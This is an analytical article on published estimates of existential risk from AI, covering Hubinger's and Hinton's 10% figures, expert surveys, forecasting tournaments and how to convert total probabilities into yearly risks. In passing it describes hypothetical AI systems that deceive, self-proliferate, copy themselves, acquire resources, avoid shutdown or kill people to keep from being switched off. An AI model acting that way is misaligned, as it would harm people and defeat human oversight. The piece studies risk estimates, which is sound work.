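# Expert estimates of existential risk from AI, and how to weigh a 10% risk in personal decisions

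## What a 10% estimate does and does not say

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects or control over its future. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes two broad routes that worry experts. People could turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it. Many researchers and executives have estimated p(doom), the informal name for the probability of such an outcome, and several of the best-known estimates are at or near 10%.

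The 10% figure reached a mass audience in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as people intend (alignment science), wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He was backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Financial Express reported that Hubinger was giving his own view, not Anthropic's, and that he called the risk from today's models low. The same week, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about the risk. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", though "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He thought it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%.

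Both men were stating a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 10% is as confident of the claim as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. A credence doesn't have to be based on a count of past cases, and no such count exists here. Scribner reports that Hinton told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complains that the figure is "not grounded on science". Hinton and Huang therefore hardly differ on where the number comes from, but they differ on what to do with it. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

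Neither statement is very precise. Hubinger gave only a lower bound, so his actual credence could be 11% or 60%. Hinton rejected 1% and accepted 10%, but his estimate could be well above or below 10%. In an earlier interview, reported by Fortune, he gave a range of 10% to 20% and called it a "wild guess". He thought nearly all experts could agree only that the risk was between 1% and 99%.

### What would have to happen

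Hubinger's post and Hinton's *Newsnight* answer are about the death of every human being. Many of the figures that reporters print beside theirs are about something else. Scribner notes that some people who give a p(doom) mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Hinton's range of 10% to 20% has been reported with different meanings. In the Fortune interview it was the chance that AI systems "take over". *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range as his chance of human extinction within three decades. A takeover could leave people alive, so extinction through a takeover cannot be more likely than the takeover itself.

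Paul Christiano, co-author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, also warned that week of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Such a loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of what Scribner calls "a catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%, but that phrase is broad enough to include other outcomes as well.

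Some of these outcomes include others. Any event that kills everyone also kills a tenth of humanity, and any event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills more than a million people. A consistent person must therefore give an outcome at least as high a probability as any more severe outcome it includes. If someone gives the mildest of these outcomes a 10% probability, a reader can infer only that their estimate for extinction is no higher than 10%, and it could be a thousand times lower.

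*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Scribner charted alongside the extinction estimates, sets a far lower bar. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. In three rounds of the Delphi method, experts answered anonymously, saw the group's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. For each of 24 AI risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

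"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. The team first set the threshold for losses at 10 billion dollars, then raised it because some AI risks already do more damage than that in a year. An expert could therefore give catastrophe a 15% chance while picturing no deaths and a tenfold increase in today's losses.

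The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards. The highest average, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and self-proliferation. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21%. The average was 12.8% even for false information that AI systems spread by accident.

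Saeri and colleagues compare these results with forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity. The tournament estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The threshold explains only part of the gap, because the two groups of respondents also differed. The survey team acknowledges that its experts specialize in AI risk but have no forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers.

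The University of Queensland (2026) announced the findings as "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI" within five years. The panel gave no number for AI as a whole, and Saeri and colleagues did not assess the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens. They warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, which would greatly affect that chance. As a rough calculation, it would be 21.5% if the less likely catastrophes happened only alongside the most likely one. Eighteen independent risks of exactly 10% each would give 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. So "at least 10%" is true but gives little information about the overall risk. It is also no evidence for Hubinger's figure, since it concerns a much milder outcome in half the time.

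### What the estimate assumes

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a conditional claim about what follows if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* was therefore wrong to call his near-certainty, Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure and Amodei's range "different numbers on the same claim".

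Two people can arrive at the same 10% estimate for different reasons. One might be certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but see only a 10% chance that anyone builds it within the decade. The other might see a 50% chance that someone builds it, and a 20% chance of disaster if so. They would disagree about much else, including whether it is worth trying to make such systems safe.

Hubinger's estimate also depends on how fast AI progresses. He wrote that his worry is superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. If he came to expect slower progress, his ten-year figure should fall, even if he still thought superintelligence would be just as dangerous.

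The survey figures depend on the policies experts assume. Saeri and colleagues asked for a second set of ratings on the assumption that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The average for dangerous capabilities then fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the average for AI misalignment, where systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, fell by eight points to 9%. Each expert had to imagine what those efforts would be, so they may have been rating quite different policies. Both sets of ratings assume a particular scenario, so a forecast would also require each expert to estimate how likely each scenario is.

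### From a total to a yearly rate

A probability is hard to use without a deadline, and it is hard to compare two with different deadlines. The usual remedy is to convert both to an annual hazard, which is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not already happened.

Suppose that the hazard is the same every year, and call it h. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − h)^n. If P is the chance that the event happens at some point in those n years, then (1 − h)^n = 1 − P, and so

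h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Dividing a total probability by the number of years gives roughly the annual risk when the probability is small, but understates it when the probability is large. A 50% risk over ten years equals a constant risk of 6.7% a year, whereas dividing by ten gives 5%.

Small changes in wording matter. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* correctly gives Hubinger's estimate as "within the next decade", but the summary above it gives it as "this decade". If "this decade" means by the end of 2030, the same 10% applies to a little over four years. The table applies the formula to both readings and to some other estimates.

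| Estimate | Probability | Period | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans dead "within the next decade" | 10% | 10 years | 1.05% |
| The same, by the end of "this decade", as in the Los Angeles Times summary | 10% | 4.3 years | 2.4% |
| Extinction within three decades, Hinton's range in Snoswell and colleagues | 10–20% | 30 years | 0.35–0.74% |
| Any outcome given 10% by 2100 | 10% | 74 years | 0.14% |
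| Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, in Saeri and colleagues | 21.5% | 5 years | 4.7% |

A 10% risk over ten years thus means more than seven times the yearly risk of 10% by 2100. Hinton's headline estimate has barely moved, and at 10% it is now at the bottom of his old range, but the period has shrunk. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), reports him saying that he once placed the danger 30 to 50 years off, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or less. A 10% risk over one decade implies three times the yearly risk of 10% over three decades, a change that the percentages alone would not show.

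Different time frames also explain part of the disagreement with Huang. According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), he insisted that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030. A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly at 1.05% a year, implies about a 4% chance of extinction by the end of 2030, and less if most of the danger comes late in the decade. Huang also rejects the ten-year figure, so the two sides still disagree, but less than the two headlines suggest.

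A steady rate is a doubtful assumption for AI. If an annual hazard of 1.05% persisted for thirty years, the total would reach 27% (1 − 0.9^3), but Hubinger's post does not commit him to a constant hazard. He considers present models a low risk and fears a later kind of system, which suggests a hazard that starts low and climbs. A rate of 0.1% a year for five years and then 2% a year for five more also adds up to 10%. If superintelligence arrives and people learn to control it, the hazard could then drop close to zero, and the thirty-year total would stay not far above 10%. If they merely get lucky for a decade, the hazard could keep climbing.

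### Nine times in ten

Someone who estimates a 10% risk over the next decade expects humanity to survive it. In ten cases with the same risk, they would expect humanity to survive in nine. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will be the outcome that a forecaster who said 10% in 2026 thought most likely.

A 10% estimate is very hard to check. The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain, which takes many days to check. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecast if it did. Saeri and colleagues give a similar caution about the milder catastrophes they cover, writing that their averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

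Surviving the decade would be only weak evidence against a 10% estimate of extinction over that period. If one person puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.1%, they give survival probabilities of 0.9 and 0.999, so survival favours the second estimate by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1. An observer who began with even odds on which of the two was right would end the decade at about 53 to 47 in favour of the lower estimate.

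## The survey of AI researchers

Hubinger and Hinton gave their own views. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has tried since 2016 to find out what AI researchers in general believe. Journalists often rely on its surveys when they write about what "AI researchers" expect.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 round, which had the most respondents so far. The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people they reached, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

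The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. In a pilot, more people replied when the team offered them $50, so it offered everyone $50 to take the survey, which took about 16 minutes. It also sent at least four reminders. Ninety-five percent of those who began the survey finished it.

### Four ways of asking

Earlier rounds had shown the organisers that small changes in wording can change people's answers, so they asked about the worst outcomes in several ways. They told all respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will one day exist, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

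At the end of the survey, each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random. About half were asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A quarter were asked how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause one of these outcomes. The last quarter were asked the first question with the time limit "within the next 100 years".

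| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that most respondents never saw the 100-year question. Some critics have concluded from its 655 answers that most respondents skipped it. About 95% of all respondents answered one of the three extinction questions.

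The medians of 5% and 10% are closer than they look. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, and the median was 5%. If just over 3 in every 100 respondents had raised their answers to 10%, the median would have doubled. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to stay at one round number until enough answers change, then jump to the next.

The means are higher than the medians because a few very large answers pull them up. On the question about long-run outcomes, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, and the median was 5%. For example, if five people answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 84%, their median would be 5% and their mean would be 20%. The median is the middle respondent's answer, so the mean is the better summary for a reader who wants to give every respondent's estimate equal weight, including the most extreme ones.

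### "Half of AI researchers say 10%"

The median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10% in 2022, when only 162 people answered it, and again in 2023, so at least half of the answers each time were 10% or higher. The slogan that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction is based on this result, but it should say "10% or more", and the result comes from the question with the highest answers of the four.

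VentureBeat reported that "roughly half of all respondents" saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. Grace and colleagues also write "greater than 10%" in one passage, but in their abstract and chart they count everyone who answered 10% or higher. Because 10% is such a common answer, the two counts could differ a lot.

The slogan also leaves out the second half of the outcome, disempowerment. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how respondents divided the probability between literal extinction and disempowerment. Some wrote in comments that they had other outcomes in mind, and she thinks the share for extinction may be low.

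Only the third question had a deadline, which was 100 years. At a constant annual risk, 10% over 100 years is about 0.105% a year, a tenth of the rate implied by Hubinger's 10% over ten years. The median answer to that question, 5%, implies about 0.05% a year. A researcher who gave 10% in this survey may therefore be much less alarmed than Hubinger.

Respondents also disagreed widely, with answers to the general question ranging from 0% to 100% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Most (68%) thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of the 671 who answered a question about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% thought those concerns were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

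Kauk put the general question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the 10% in his title is their answer. He warns that their answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect training data that includes published expert polls. Someone who checks the slogan with a chatbot may therefore just be getting the survey's results repeated.

### The next round

AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in December 2024 but released the results only in September 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered the question on extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania discusses a December 2024 survey that is evidently the same one. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave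 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Researchers' median estimate doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but a shift of a few percentage points in the share of people saying 10% would be enough to produce that change. Only about a tenth of those invited replied this time, so a change in who took part could also explain some of the increase. The previous change, between 2022 and 2023, was a decrease. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

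### The people who did not reply

The survey had a 15% response rate, so its results could be far from the views of all the researchers invited. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The true share among those invited could be anywhere from 7%, if every nonrespondent would have given a lower probability, to 92%, if every nonrespondent would have given 10% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but the response rate alone isn't enough to determine where the true share lies between them.

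A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the results suspected that the true figure is well below 47%. The commenter argued that many AI researchers aren't concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who did.

Grace replies that response rates near 10% are normal for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. The invitation didn't mention risk, so the topic could not have affected most people's decision to open the survey. Grace adds that about 15% of those who opened it left without answering anything, and that they could have seen at most three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction.

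Her team also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied there gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America, so the lower response rate in Asia probably reduced the overall figure.

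None of that measures concern about AI directly. Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to be campaigners, and their median on the extinction questions was also 5%. This is a good answer to the claim that a committed minority produced the result, but a weaker one to the commenter's point about people who never replied.

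On the question about long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. If roughly 48% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%, though many researchers would still be worried. A gap of nine or ten points between people who answer surveys about the future of AI and people who ignore them is plausible.

It is also uncertain whether researchers who have thought more about the subject worry more. On the extinction questions, those who had thought a lot gave a median of 9%. On the question about long-run outcomes, Grace and colleagues report two results that can't both be right. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of more than 10%, which would put their median above 10%. In another, the median for people who had thought more is 5%.

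### Naming the catastrophe first

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading the questions. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" point of view, and argued that asking people for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat.

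Grace replies to such complaints that people who disapproved of the questions would have dropped out partway, and hardly anyone did. She adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Both points are about who stayed in the survey, so they don't settle whether someone who has never considered human extinction writes down 5% because being asked for its probability makes it seem like a real possibility.

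A better test is to ask researchers about AI without naming a catastrophe. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) did this in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* They work at University College London and criticize the AI Impacts survey, which they think treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv since 2020, and offered no payment.

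They got 4,260 usable responses. The 7.6% response rate they report matches the number of people who started the survey, while usable responses come to about 4% of invitations. Non-response is at least as strong a reason to distrust these results as it is to distrust the AI Impacts results.

The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The survey team sorted the answers from 3,718 people into 51 categories. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

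The category for existential risk was narrow. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and disempowerment (1%). The disempowerment category included an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which would be an existential catastrophe. Together, the four categories account for 10.4% at most, which is still a small minority. The combined share may be lower because the team could file one answer under several categories.

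O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives. The figure is useful evidence about researchers' priorities, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The AI Impacts survey found similar priorities. When it asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals wasn't in the top five.

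Still, a 10% chance that everyone dies, or that humanity permanently loses control of its future, would seem more worrying than deepfakes. If many researchers give such an estimate when asked but few bring up the risk themselves, some of them may not hold the belief very firmly and may have given a number only because the survey asked for one.

### Round numbers and shifting answers

Another worry is that people answer 5% when they mean something tiny. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events and answered in odds.

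Grace doubts that this happened in her survey, because someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and wants to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%. If people who answered 5% meant less than 1%, it would also be hard to know what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant. She is probably right that most people who answered 5% didn't mean one in a million, but they may well have meant anything from 2% to 8%.

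Changes of wording also had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, and the team could not explain the gap of almost seventy years. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of even the averaged answers.

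The extinction answers were steadier, with medians of 5% or 10% throughout. Grace cautiously concludes that the typical respondent puts the total risk, from any AI cause at any time, at 5% or more, because the typical answer was at least 5% for extinction within 100 years and at least 5% for extinction through loss of control alone.

The answers are slightly inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than a catastrophe from AI advances in general. Yet 51% of the people asked about loss of control gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked about AI in general. A four-point gap between groups of this size could be chance, but the 2022 medians showed the same pattern, at 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general. People may give higher estimates when a question names a vivid cause, even though the question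 then covers fewer possibilities.

### What AI researchers are expert in

Respondents know how AI systems work and how quickly they have improved. This helps them judge whether future systems will be hard to control, but helps much less in predicting how governments, companies and armies will use them, or whether anyone will stop in time. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill, and that when answers differ this widely, most of them must be far from the truth. The group's estimates can also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which it gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

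Grace gives two reasons to collect the guesses anyway. The first is that the surveys disprove an old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, even if the respondents are bad at forecasting. The second is that policy always rests on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She doesn't claim that the survey guesses are very accurate, and suggests that they are a better reason for further study than for acting on the exact numbers.

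### Asking the people who study the risk

In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave estimates ahead of a conference, the Summit on Existential Security. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. AI researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a median of 5% for a similar outcome over a longer period.

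These 59 people have thought far more about the subject than most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, and may have learned something the others haven't. But people who think the risk is one in a thousand rarely devote their careers to it. The high estimates could be a result of studying the risk or the reason these people chose to study it, and we can't tell which from the survey. The figures also include only people who agreed to make their answers public.

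The same contrast gives a rough idea of how much AI safety researchers could have distorted the AI Impacts results. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and Grace treats that as a rough upper limit on the share who work in AI safety. If a tenth of the December 2024 respondents averaged 34%, like the summit group, the rest must have averaged about 16% for the overall mean to be 18%. Safety researchers would then have raised the mean by only about two points, so they can't explain most of the result.

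Selection can be even stronger when interviewers pick people one by one. SMARTmania describes a series of interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10%, which he calls absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

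Even a small poll without that kind of recruitment can find a wide range of views. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others said the risk was low and the evidence very weak. A third group said far too little is known to make an estimate, and a median leaves out such answers.

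## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The AI Impacts survey took about 16 minutes to complete, and nobody will score its answers about extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran a much more demanding exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams for months and could then revise them. They could earn money for accuracy and good arguments.

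The tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in short-range forecasting contests. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other possible dangers. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, swaps the two group sizes, but that must be a slip, because she also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

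### From private forecasts to team debate

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, called for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The pay was $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The notice appeared on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can and often prioritize AI risk. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

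*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated and revised again. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

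The organisers asked about two levels of disaster. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. "Extinction" meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so it included outcomes with a few survivors. Neither definition covers a future in which AI permanently takes control but leaves most people alive.

### Scoring forecasts about 2100

FRI could promise prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030 and award them once the outcomes were known. That doesn't work for extinction by 2100, because few participants will be alive then, and a forecaster who gets paid only if humanity survives would earn the most by always forecasting zero risk.

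FRI's solution was reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains the basic version. The organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into teams, and each team predicts another team's median forecast. If that median is 2%, a prediction of 2% scores well and a prediction of 10% scores badly. The scores are ready within days, even if the event is decades away.

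The method should reward honest thinking because the teams can't coordinate. They share only the evidence, and each team knows the other is studying it too, so a forecaster's best guess about the other team's answer is their best guess about the truth. If everyone else reports that guess, a forecaster can't gain by reporting something else. The argument fails if people can collude, or if everyone expects everyone else to write an obvious round number, so the rules must discourage both. Karger and colleagues call the result a "silver-standard" measure and recommend trusting it only where it also helps predict things people can check.

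In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Someone convinced that the risk was 30% could forecast 30% without losing money, as long as they predicted that others would disagree. The money therefore gave participants a reason to study the question and understand the other side, but their own long-range forecasts depended on their honesty. Reciprocal scoring also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares.

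### Experts at 3%, superforecasters below half a percent

Hadshar reports the following median forecasts for disasters caused by AI.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
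| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' 12% is the only median near 10%, and it's for a catastrophe that could leave up to nine-tenths of humanity alive. Their 3% estimate for extinction comes from 29 people. If the annual risk were constant from 2022 to 2100, that would be about 0.04% a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would be about 0.005% a year. Hubinger's 10% over ten years implies an annual rate more than 25 times the experts'.

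Individual estimates varied enormously around these medians. Among experts and superforecasters combined, the 5th percentile for the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, even after excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero. The highest estimates were similar to those of the most worried AI researchers.

The two camps argued about whether an AI system could kill everyone. Participants with low estimates pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. They also expected people to defend themselves and governments to regulate AI. Participants with high estimates replied that many methods are possible, including engineered diseases, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once. They thought it could also have a motive,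 because people might otherwise switch it off.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. It suggests that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, it notes that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the long run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. The first pattern is weak evidence, because someone who thinks that only much more advanced systems will be dangerous would also make ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones.

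The format may also have been at fault. In *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey noticed nobody in his group with substantial expertise in machine learning. He felt that 59 questions spread the debate too thinly, and he couldn't get sceptics to look closely enough at recent AI progress, which many of them took for hype. In comments under FRI's announcement, other participants wrote that comment threads were poorly suited to such complex topics and that fixed teams may have made people stubborn. A reader there reported that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

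### Eight weeks on one question

FRI tested some of these explanations in April and May 2023, with fewer people and a single topic. The study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts whom FRI found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

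This time the question was about existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. But three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention politicians and the public began paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release, not to anything the sceptics had said. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so neither group's median represents what experts or forecasters in general believe.

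Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed. Both also expected powerful AI. The sceptics put a 90% chance on AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the concerned group put it at 88%.

Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Finding one would worry the sceptics, who wanted to see demonstrations, and finding none would reassure the concerned. But for a typical pair of a sceptic and a concerned forecaster, who were 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would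 narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points on average, so most of their disagreement was about things that nobody will observe this decade.

Some of the disagreement was about timing. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one of several bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The median was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. A sceptic can therefore see a serious long-term risk from AI and still expect almost no danger in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

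This reflected the groups' different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out the large mammals of most continents. Eight weeks of discussion gave neither group a decisive reason to abandon its starting point. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so a low estimate didn't always mean a lack of concern.

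### Three years later

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it 8.6%. For that result and three language-model test scores, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

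Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical member's, which is a reason to take medians more seriously than any one person's p(doom).

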